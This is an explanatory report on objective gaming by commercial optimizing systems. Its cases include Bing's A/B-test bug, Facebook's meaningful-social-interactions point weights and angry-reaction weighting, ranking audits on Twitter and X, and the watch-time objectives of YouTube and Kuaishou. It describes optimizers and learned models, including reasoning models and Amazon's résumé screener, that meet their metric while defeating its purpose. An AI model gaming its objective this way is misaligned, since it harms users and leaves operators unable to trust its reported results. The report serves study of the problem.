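# Objective gaming by optimizing systems in commercial use: the documented cases

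## What objective gaming is and what counts as a documented case

Objective gaming occurs when software meets the objective people set for it in a way that defeats the purpose of that objective. Companies use a great deal of software to optimize numbers. A news feed ranks posts by the comments they will probably attract, a pricing program looks for the price that earns the most, and a dispatch system tries to cut late deliveries. Each number stands in for something that the company, its customers or the public want, and sometimes the number improves without any improvement in what they want. Reported cases come from feeds, video recommenders, advertising auctions, pricing and trading software, food delivery, driving systems and chatbots, and the strength of the evidence for them varies a lot.

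Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly call objective gaming "specification gaming" or "reward hacking". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its everyday example is a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the mark without learning anything. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during a model's training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation, before or after release. "Objective gaming" covers both uses, as well as gaming by software that follows fixed rules and does not learn.

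In this report, the objective is the quantity a company sets a system to raise or lower, or the rule it sets the system to follow. The operator is the company that runs the system and chooses the objective. An optimizer is software that chooses actions to improve an objective, whether by learning, search or fixed rules. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, and nearly every commercial objective is a proxy.

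Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room quickly and breaks nothing. The design specification is what the designer writes down, perhaps a penalty for slowness and another for coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. Objective gaming occurs when the behaviour meets the design specification but not the ideal one.

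*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why designers don't simply write down the true goal as the objective. The goal may be reached too rarely to guide the system, like a breakthrough at the end of a long research project, or it may be hard to describe exactly, like a suitably polite tone. Businesses run into both problems. Whether a customer will still be using a service in three years is close to what the operator wants to know, but the operator finds out far too late to use the answer in ranking today's search results.

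The problem with relying on a proxy is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Goodhart's own version, from 1975, was narrower and concerned monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the law into four mechanisms. The simplest, called regressional, requires only a noisy metric. Suppose the metric *M* equals the true goal *G* plus a random error. Selecting the cases with the highest *M* favors both a high *G* and an error that happens to raise *M*, so *G* comes out lower than *M*. This happens with any inexact metric. In the extremal kind, optimization pushes into a range where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, the intervention itself breaks the relation, as when a teacher alters the grades and nobody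 learns more. In the adversarial kind, someone else with different goals breaks the relation.

The damage depends partly on how large the gap between metric and goal can get. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study heavy-tailed gaps, meaning that very large ones are rare but not vanishingly so. They construct an example in which optimizing the metric beyond some point no longer helps. The proverb therefore overstates the problem, since making a measure a target does not spoil every measure to the same degree.

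### The Bing ranking bug

One commercial example comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft tests changes to Bing with A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a product and compare the metrics. In one test, a bug caused Bing to show a group of users very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user in that group rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%.

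Those figures were closely related to the ones Microsoft's top executives cared about most. Two of their long-term goals for Bing were revenue per search and query share, which is Bing's share of all search engine queries. Someone who took the experiment's results at face value would have released the bug.

Kohavi and colleagues explain that when the ordinary search results get worse, people who do not find what they want try again, which adds queries. People also click on more advertisements, because the advertisements look better next to worse results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money for a while before its customers go elsewhere.

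To find out what Bing should have been counting, they took the query total apart:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenters fix the number of users when they split people into groups, so the measure to compare is queries per user, which equals sessions per user times queries per session. When search improves, sessions per user should rise because satisfied people come back, while queries per session should, if anything, fall because people find their answers sooner.

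Some invented figures make the problem plain:

| Version of the search engine | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Worse results, same number of visits | 10 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Better results, more visits, quicker answers | 10.5 | 1.8 | 18.9 |

The worse search engine scores 10% higher on queries per user and the better one scores 5.5% lower, but the better one scores higher on sessions per user.

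Queries per session also falls when people give up, though, so a search engine can't simply try to lower it. Kohavi and colleagues therefore want it as low as possible only if users complete their task, which is hard for a search engine to observe. They recommend raising sessions per user, and Bing made that metric a key part of its criterion for judging experiments.

The evidence that the bug caused the two increases is strong, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. The evidence for the long-run harm is weaker. The paper's account of the bug includes no figure for sessions per user, so the claim that customers would have drifted away rests on reasoning and knowledge of the business.

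A programming mistake produced this ranking, not software searching for ways to make people search more. The episode matters because an optimizer that tried thousands of rankings and kept whichever raised queries or revenue per user would have kept this one. It would then have continued searching for rankings that raised those metrics further, even if they were worse for users.

A company that approves changes by A/B test is running a slow version of the same search, with its own engineers proposing the variants. An earlier list of pitfalls by some of the same Microsoft researchers begins with the danger of choosing a criterion that a team can easily beat by doing something "clearly 'wrong' from a business perspective". In the book chapter *Introduction and Motivation*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu write that revenue, taken alone, could lead a team to plaster the site with advertisements. Bing weighs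 it against sessions per user and other signs of how people are faring. Revenue can still be a useful measure in some cases. On Microsoft's property site, MSN Real Estate, a redesigned search box raised revenue per user by almost 10% because more people clicked through to partner sites, and Kohavi and colleagues count that as a plain success. The number rose in both experiments, so telling them apart requires knowing what the users were doing.

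### Where the gap comes from

The gap between an objective and its purpose can have three origins.

Sometimes the optimizer itself discovers, through learning or search, a way of scoring well that nobody had in mind. A much-repeated laboratory example is the boat that circles for points and never finishes its race. Rudner and Toner describe a commercial example, Amazon's résumé-screening tool. Amazon trained the tool on the résumés of people it had hired before, so the tool's working objective was resemblance to past hires rather than merit. The tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Nobody had programmed it to do this, and engineers on the project noticed only after several months.

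Sometimes the gaming comes from participants. Publishers, sellers or riders work out what the software measures and supply more of it, and the software rewards them with reach, sales or jobs. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the pattern with a supposed case from colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. The optimizer in a case like this may be quite crude, because the people around it supply the ingenuity.

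Sometimes designers create the gap between the stated objective and the intended one by choosing a rule that the software then follows exactly. Rudner and Toner give an office example that involves no software. Management wants staff to understand a subject, so it requires everyone to attend a yearly training session, which the staff mostly ignore. They comply without exploiting a loophole, because the rule requires only attendance.

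Real cases can mix these origins. Participants may flood a system with material that happens to score well, and a learning system may then amplify it beyond anything they planned. But the origin affects what to expect next. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so gaps found by the optimizer should become more of a problem as software improves. A badly written rule does harm at any level of capability. Discovery by the optimizer is also the hardest origin to prove from outside, because an outsider sees only the result, which a line of code or a crowd of clever sellers could also have produced.

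### Whose intention the outcome defeats

Most definitions of objective gaming judge a system's behavior by what its designer intended. That works in a laboratory, where the designer is usually the only person with a stake. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use a wider test, under which an action games the specification if it scores highly and either the model's developers or its users did not intend it. Including users matters a great deal in commerce, because the people who set an objective and the people affected by it often want different things.

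For any commercial case, one therefore has to ask whether the outcome defeated the intention of the operator, the customer or the public. The Bing bug harmed searchers immediately, while it helped Microsoft's business in the short run and, if the paper is right, hurt it later. Other systems never work against their operator. Rudner and Toner note that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm because its designer is malicious or indifferent. If an operator's goal is to make more money, a program that does so at customers' expense has not gamed the operator's objective. It may still defeat a purpose that customers or the law attach to the activity, but an account of the case then has to name that purpose and not credit the operator with a better aim than it had.

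Rudner and Toner write that the ideal specification for social media would "presumably" be to maximize user engagement without radicalizing anyone. That may be right, but only a record of what a social media company was trying to do could settle it.

### The boundary and the four tests

This report excludes two related kinds of failure, malfunctions and deliberate cheating by people. Knight Capital's trading loss of August 2012 was a malfunction that served no objective anybody had set. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The defective old code on that server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Volkswagen's diesel software was deliberate cheating, to which the company pleaded guilty,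 according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* (2017). The software detected emissions tests and ran the full emissions controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

What remains inside the boundary still varies from rumour to proof. A case counts as documented if it passes four tests:

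1. A document establishes what the objective was. An outsider's guess from the system's behaviour is not enough.
2. The system met the metric: the number moved the way the operator wanted, or the software followed the rule.
3. The purpose failed, and somebody can say whose purpose it was.
4. Evidence shows that pursuit of the objective produced the failure, where a weaker account would only suppose it.

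The Bing episode meets these tests for evidence. The executives' goals are on record, the related metrics rose, the search results were very poor, and a randomized experiment links the rise to the poor results. But no optimizer was pursuing those metrics, so the episode is an illustration, not a case. Amazon's résumé software did learn the unwanted pattern, but Rudner and Toner add that it is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice, so it is a shaky example from deployment.

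The fourth test is the one where a plausible story is most easily mistaken for evidence. A platform that maximizes engagement may contain a good deal of extremist material because of that objective, or because users went looking for the material or their friends sent it to them. Rudner and Toner write only that "it appears" that such material can be highly engaging for some users. Choosing between these explanations requires an experiment that changes only the objective, internal records that trace the effect, or an investigator with access to the system.

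## Facebook's news feed and the "meaningful social interactions" score

Facebook's News Feed is the scroll of friends' photos, news links and videos that people see when they open Facebook, and ranking software determines what appears at the top. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, changed the goal of News Feed's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with each other. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result and presented this as a sacrifice.

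Facebook also had a business reason, which it publicized less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, the posts people wrote about their own lives had been declining for years, and the company feared that users might eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, trace both motives through internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. In one training video, an employee said that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them anyway. Within about a year, Facebook's own researchers had found cases where protecting users conflicted with the company's business interests.

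### The point system

Each time someone refreshes the feed, the software predicts how that person will respond to each available post, combines the predictions into one score and sorts the posts by it. From 2018 Facebook built the ranking around a metric it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth five. A significant comment, message, reshare or event RSVP was worth 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

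According to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff put together the first version of these weights in just over a month, and someone asked in an internal note how they could use rigorous research to set the value of a like against a comment in that time. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN Business that the change was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She added that it was based on a good deal of research and that Facebook had tested several versions before launch.

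Two hypothetical posts illustrate the effect of the weights: a family photo and a provocative political remark that starts a quarrel.

| Interaction | Points each | Family photo | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 40 (40 points) | 10 (10 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 (50 points) | 15 (75 points) |
| Significant comments | 30 | 3 (90 points) | 25 (750 points) |
| Reshares with text | 30 | 0 | 5 (150 points) |
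| Total | | 53 interactions, 180 points | 55 interactions, 985 points |

The posts draw almost the same number of responses, but the quarrel scores over five times as much. The multipliers could narrow the gap. If only friends responded to the photo and only strangers joined the quarrel, a friend's response would have to count about five and a half times as much as a stranger's for the photo to draw level. (The real ranking works from predictions for one viewer at a time, not from finished counts, but the weights have the same effect.)

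The weights had some basis, since writing a comment takes more effort than pressing a button, and effort is a fair sign that someone cares. But people also make an effort when they are furious, and the basic point values give 25 congratulations and 25 insults the same score. Facebook knew about this problem. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list an internal note with a plan to stop bullying, excessive comments and engagement bait from counting toward the metric.

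### Downstream scoring

One component of the ranking, "downstream MSI", estimated how many comments and shares a post would attract as it spread from the user to friends, and from them to others. A high estimate moved the post up in the user's feed.

Suppose the software predicts that two posts will each earn six points from a user called Ana. There is no chance that she will reshare the first and a one-in-ten chance that she will reshare the second. If she does, people who receive it through her reshare, directly or indirectly, will produce 200 points on average. The second post's expected downstream value is therefore 0.1 × 200 = 20 points, which gives it a total score of 26, compared with 6 for the first, although Ana is no more interested in it. Facebook's actual model was surely more complicated, but it worked on the same principle.

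Downstream scoring favors material that spreads easily among strangers, although the change was meant to bring friends and family together. In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. He wrote that harmful and false content could go viral before the company caught it, and that publishers and political operatives said they were relying more on negativity because the ranking favored reshares.

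### What Facebook's researchers found

The change mostly achieved its business aim. In tests in August 2018, time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. One memo also described a benefit directly related to the public aim. Users found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances, and it was more trustworthy.

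Data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. Hagey and Horwitz judge that the harm from favoring comments and reshares outweighed the benefits, but they give no figures for comparing the two. The finding about reshares also doesn't by itself show that the ranking was at fault, since people might share such material anyway.

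Complaints also came from outside Facebook. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official about a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal stories had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a stake in the matter because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously enough to cite it in a memo.

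In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks but ended up using what worked. Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

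These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians may prefer to blame Facebook for a nasty campaign. The Polish team's account is more credible than a general complaint because the team described its own conduct and gave a number. A statistic from the security firm Constella Intelligence is much less useful. The firm found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and social issues rose 43% over 15 months, but that period began before the ranking change, with the Catalan independence clashes of fall 2017, which could account for much of the rise.

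Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, replied that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the company has an integrity team to track down such exploits. His reply is a fair description of the Polish and Spanish cases, but it fits the weights less well because Facebook chose them itself.

### The angry reaction

Some of the best evidence comes from the history of the weight Facebook gave to emoji reactions. From 2017, its ranking counted each "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" reaction as five likes. In a message reproduced by Nieman Lab (2021), one employee asked whether this would give the feed a higher ratio of controversial to agreeable posts. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report another warning that the weight might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, to which a colleague replied, "It's possible."

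Zuckerberg suggested in a public reply that users could press "angry" to show that they disliked something. Doing so made Facebook show more of the same, because its proxy for what users wanted to see counted an angry reaction in a post's favor.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and false health claims. The company cut the weight in steps:

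| Date | Weight of the angry reaction, in likes | Weight of "love", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Staff had proposed different weights for different emotions in 2019, but the company dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute. After the weight went to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users' activity did not fall.

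The Cato Institute objected to the newspaper's emphasis on anger, noting that all the emojis had the same weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The objection has some force, because angry reactions contributed a very small share of the total points. A 2020 document listed 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes a week. At five points per emoji and one per like, anger would account for about 2 billion points, love 55 billion and likes 63 billion.

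However, ranking compares individual posts, so a small share of all points can still decide the position of posts that attract mostly anger. The researchers found the problems in those posts. The drop in misinformation after September 2020 supports this view, though Facebook adjusted other signals at around the same time, for example by no longer counting single-character comments. Until then, a comment containing only a full stop had been worth 15 likes, and people seeking reach had exploited this.

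Facebook also tried to demote harmful posts without changing what it rewarded, but this didn't work for posts with very high scores. Its software could halve the score of any post it classified as harmful. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. A post with a score that high stayed at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

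### Zuckerberg's condition and the "Big Levers" experiment

In early tests, reducing downstream scoring for civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. The integrity team then wanted to extend it to other kinds of posts.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, briefed Zuckerberg and reported his answer to colleagues in an April 2020 memo. He was open to testing the idea, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Her memo is the clearest document in the case on what Facebook was prepared to give up for MSI. Facebook had introduced MSI to measure whether the feed was doing people good. Two years later, its researchers had evidence that the score did not track that benefit for some content, but a drop in MSI could still block a fix.

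An undated internal post, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a broader test. Its authors wanted tools for use in crises, when tension in a country might turn into violence, and they planned to compare three:

- slowing posts that were moving quickly down a chain of reshares;
- showing fewer posts that had already gone through two or more reshares;
- removing downstream scoring for all content, not only civic and health posts.

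None of these requires software to classify individual posts as false or hateful. The authors saw this as an advantage in countries where Facebook had few fact-checkers and its classifiers missed a lot. The experiment would cover most of the countries in the company's highest risk tier, excluding the United States. For one month, the team would split 3% of users across the three test conditions and use another 1% as a control group. It would measure inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential content", and growth metrics including MSI and the number of sessions.

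Removing downstream scoring is a suitable test of cause because it changes little besides the objective. But the post announces a plan and gives no results. It does refer to "proven effects" on misinformation from earlier work on all three tools. When a colleague asked whether the evidence came only from the United States, an author answered that Facebook had already limited deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had seen inflammatory content fall.

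In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

### Meta's defense of ranking

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has two main replies to its critics, and they deserve separate treatment.

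Facebook denied that the 2018 change divided society. In a memo anticipating the press coverage, it argued that political polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media, and that it has fallen in some countries where many people use Facebook. The experimental evidence mostly supports the company. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a large study from the 2020 US election in which researchers replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The chronological feeds reduced engagement but had no detectable effect on polarization.

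Gauthier and colleagues then ran their own experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Turning ranking on raised engagement and shifted opinions on policy and current events about an eighth of a standard deviation in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on hostility between parties or on well-being. A different field experiment on X did change feelings toward the other party, by about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", according to an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain. But that experiment moved hostile political posts up or down in the feed, a more targeted change than turning ranking on or off.

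So the evidence doesn't establish that Facebook's score polarized whole countries. The score could have been a bad measure of meaningful interaction whether or not it affected national politics.

The second reply is that people are worse off without ranking. In slides from May 2018 titled "Is Ranking Good?", a Facebook employee called the evidence for ranking extensive and nearly universal, because usage dropped immediately wherever Facebook turned it off. The same employee thought that ranking also made friendships shallower, since people can add a friend without having to see that friend's dull posts. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. Adam Mosseri, the head of Meta's Instagram, made a similar case for ranking in September 2026, when Australia was considering a law that would let users opt out of algorithmic feeds. He said that engagement can fall by as much as 50% in a chronological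 feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply, because companies, brands and publishers swamp the feed (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

Constantin answers that Australian legislators regard high engagement as the problem, so a fall in it is not much of a warning. That answers the 50% figure but not the satisfaction scores, which are a better guide to what users want. Mosseri's statement would be more convincing if published figures supported it. Even then, it only compares ranking with no ranking. A ranked feed can be better than a chronological one and still reward quarrels, and Facebook's researchers were mostly arguing about what to rank for.

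### Tests on Twitter and X

Outsiders can't rerun Facebook's 2018 change, but they have checked whether the same pattern appears on another platform that ranks by engagement. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful of these audits, conducted on Twitter in February 2023. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they couldn't select only the favorable results afterward.

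The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. A browser extension covered the screen during collection so that nobody saw the tweets early. Participants then rated the tweets in random order on the emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, whether a political tweet attacked the other side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

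The results below are differences between the ranked and the chronological tweets, expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings ordinarily vary. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
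| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for objective gaming. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the ranked feed succeeded in increasing the time people spent on the platform. But users only slightly preferred its selection of tweets overall to a chronological one, and they liked its political tweets less. The slight overall preference partly fits Mosseri's claim, while the result for political tweets fits the complaints about Facebook's 2018 change, which the company's data scientists traced to politics and news.

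Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that the user most wanted, out of the roughly 20 they had collected. It contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as in the ranked feed, so asking people what they want does not fully solve the problem. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, and the audit covered a single point in time.

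In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X in the fall of 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. They used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to each user, then checked which posts the algorithm promoted. For each person, they correlated that person's ranking of the values with how strongly each value appeared in the feed. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people had chosen to follow and −0.15 for what the algorithm amplified. The latter figure was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication.

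Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People tended to like and repost things that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, similar to Facebook's 30 points for a comment. A person who argues with a post would then be shown more posts to argue with, in a feedback loop.

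The loop is still a hypothesis. The evidence on participants' own behavior comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and replies made up only about 7% of engagement, so there can't have been many to analyze. Epstein and colleagues say future work must test the mechanism causally. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) goes further than the paper by stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, whereas the paper found the reverse for likes and reposts.

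### What the software selected and what publishers supplied

The software could fill a feed with quarrels by picking more of them from existing posts, or by rewarding them, which leads publishers to write more. The two explanations rest on different kinds of evidence.

There is good evidence that the software has an effect of its own through the posts it selects. Milli and colleagues compared two feeds drawn at the same moment, so any difference between them came from the choice of tweets. Facebook's tests of downstream scoring likewise changed the ranking while publishers kept posting as before.

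The evidence that the ranking changed what publishers posted is mostly testimony: Peretti's email, the Polish party's estimate and the Spanish parties' remarks. The accounts agree and come from several countries, but nobody measured what the same publishers would have posted under the old weights. An ordinary A/B test couldn't have measured this. If Facebook changes the ranking for one user in a hundred, the existing ranking still applies to the other 99, so a political party has no reason to soften its posts. The "Big Levers" experiment would have missed any such effect for the same reason, and so would have understated what a permanent change could do.

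Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this effect on supply can reconcile weak results about persuasion with a serious long-run risk. People who post learn from the ranking which messages spread, which gradually changes what is available to everyone, including users with chronological feeds. If Clementson is right, the audits on Twitter and X also understate the effect of ranking, because the chronological feed they use as a baseline already contains posts written to rank well. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that ranking also influences whom people follow. Gauthier and colleagues observed this directly when users who had the ranked feed switched on began following conservative activists and kept following them after it was switched off.

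In Facebook's case, the gap between objective and purpose may have all three origins, but they are not equally well documented. Designers created the largest part of the gap by giving a hostile comment the same 30 points as a kind one. Participants posted more hostile content once they saw that the feed rewarded it. The software learned to predict which posts would draw comments and reshares, and presumably found kinds of provocation that no designer had thought of. But none of the published documents shows it finding a way to raise the score that the weights did not already encourage.

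## Video recommenders set to maximise viewing time

YouTube's recommender chooses the videos that appear on the home page and beside whatever a person is watching. In early 2011, when the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations, his team cared most about views. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that the team then applied machine learning to the recommender and set it to maximize clicks. Views rose sharply, but many users were moving between videos without finishing any, partly because the recommendations suited them badly. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might get a clip with a misleading thumbnail, or preview image.

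In the blog post *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube conceded that its old system had favored videos that attracted clicks over those that kept people watching, and gave uploaders' "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. YouTube changed its suggested videos in March 2012, and The Next Web's *YouTube Search now ranks videos according to time spent watching* (2012) dates the same change in search to October. The new objective was the time a viewer would then spend on YouTube, including on later videos. The company reported that viewing time rose immediately. Views fell by 20%, according to Goodrow's 2021 post *On YouTube's Recommendation System*.

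The click episode is a fairly clear case of objective gaming that hurt the operator. YouTube chose the objective, the number rose, and its own staff concluded that viewers were not getting what they wanted. This all comes from the company's own account, which makes the people who fixed the problem look good, and YouTube published no experiment. Its willingness to give up a fifth of its headline number lends the account some support, though it also had a commercial reason to switch, since longer viewing leaves more room for advertisements.

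### How a model learns to predict viewing time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a two-stage system. One model selects candidate videos for a user, and a second ranks them, mainly by expected viewing time per impression (one showing of a video's thumbnail to one person).

To predict viewing time, YouTube adapted logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no questions. Ordinary logistic regression would estimate the odds of a click, which is the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones. YouTube's version weights each clicked impression by the seconds the person then watched, so a click followed by 200 seconds of viewing counts as 200 clicks. Each unclicked impression keeps a weight of one.

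Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, set out why this works. Take *N* impressions, of which *k* led to clicks, and let $T_i$ be the seconds watched after click *i*. The model learns these odds:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k} = \frac{\sum_i T_i / N}{1-k/N} = \frac{E[T]}{1-p}$$

Here *E*[*T*] is the average viewing time per impression, with unclicked impressions counted as zero, and *p* is the share of impressions that people click. If *p* is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the odds are close to *E*[*T*].

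Suppose YouTube shows each of two invented videos 1,000 times:

| | Misleading thumbnail | Honest thumbnail |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Seconds watched per click | 30 | 240 |
| Total seconds watched | 3,000 | 9,600 |
| True viewing time per impression | 3.0 seconds | 9.6 seconds |
| Learned odds | 3,000 ÷ 900 = 3.3 | 9,600 ÷ 960 = 10.0 |

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, while ranking by the learned odds puts it second. The odds overstate viewing time by 11% for the first video and 4% for the second, so the approximation slightly favors videos that people click often. Zhan and colleagues put YouTube's click rate at about 1%, which makes the error negligible. According to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*, half of all channels and videos have click rates between 2% and 10%, and even at those rates the error would not often change the order.

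The shortcut doesn't work on apps such as TikTok and its Chinese competitor Kuaishou, because their videos fill the screen and start without a click. Zhan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Kuaishou, tried counting a viewing as a "click" if it lasted longer than 60% of all viewings. That makes *p* equal to 0.4, so the odds overstate viewing time by two-thirds and need a correction.

### Why longer videos have an advantage

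Ranking by viewing time makes misleading thumbnails much less useful, but it also favours videos for their length, which has little to do with how much people like them. Watching half of a ten-minute video counts for five times as much as watching all of a one-minute video, even if the viewer loved the shorter one.

In its 2012 post, YouTube described creators who had quickly responded by lengthening their videos to collect more viewing time, and others who had shortened theirs so that people would watch a larger percentage. It told both groups that this might backfire, because the system looked at the whole viewing session and people abandon videos that drag. That is a fair answer to padding, but a long video that holds people moderately well still has an advantage.

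Across more than 20 billion viewings on the video app Kuaishou, Zhan and colleagues found that viewing time rose with a video's length. Over 11 months, the app's impressions shifted steadily toward longer videos. They attribute this shift to the objective of maximising viewing time and describe a feedback loop in which the system shows more long videos, collects more data about them and favors them further. But the company kept the absolute numbers confidential, and the comparison has no control group. If people were uploading more long videos during those months, impressions would have shifted anyway.

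Their correction compares each viewing with others of videos of similar length:

1. Sort past viewings by the length of the video and divide them into 30 equal groups.
2. Within each group, replace the seconds watched with a percentile, so that a viewing longer than 80% of the others in its group scores 80.
3. Train one model to predict the percentile for any user and video.
4. Convert the predicted percentile back into seconds, using the record of that group.

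On past data, the corrected model put about 71.5% of pairs of viewings in the right order, against 68.4% for a model that predicted seconds directly. Kuaishou then ran an A/B test for 24 hours, with 5% of its users, over 15 million people, in each group. These are the changes relative to the model that predicted seconds directly:

| Metric | Change with the correction | Statistically significant? |
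|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | +0.746% | Yes |
| Likes | +0.251% | No |
| Follows | −0.167% | No |
| Shares | −0.861% | No |
| Comments | +0.271% | No |

A typical improvement to Kuaishou's system adds about 0.1% to viewing time, so this was a large gain, and the company adopted the method.

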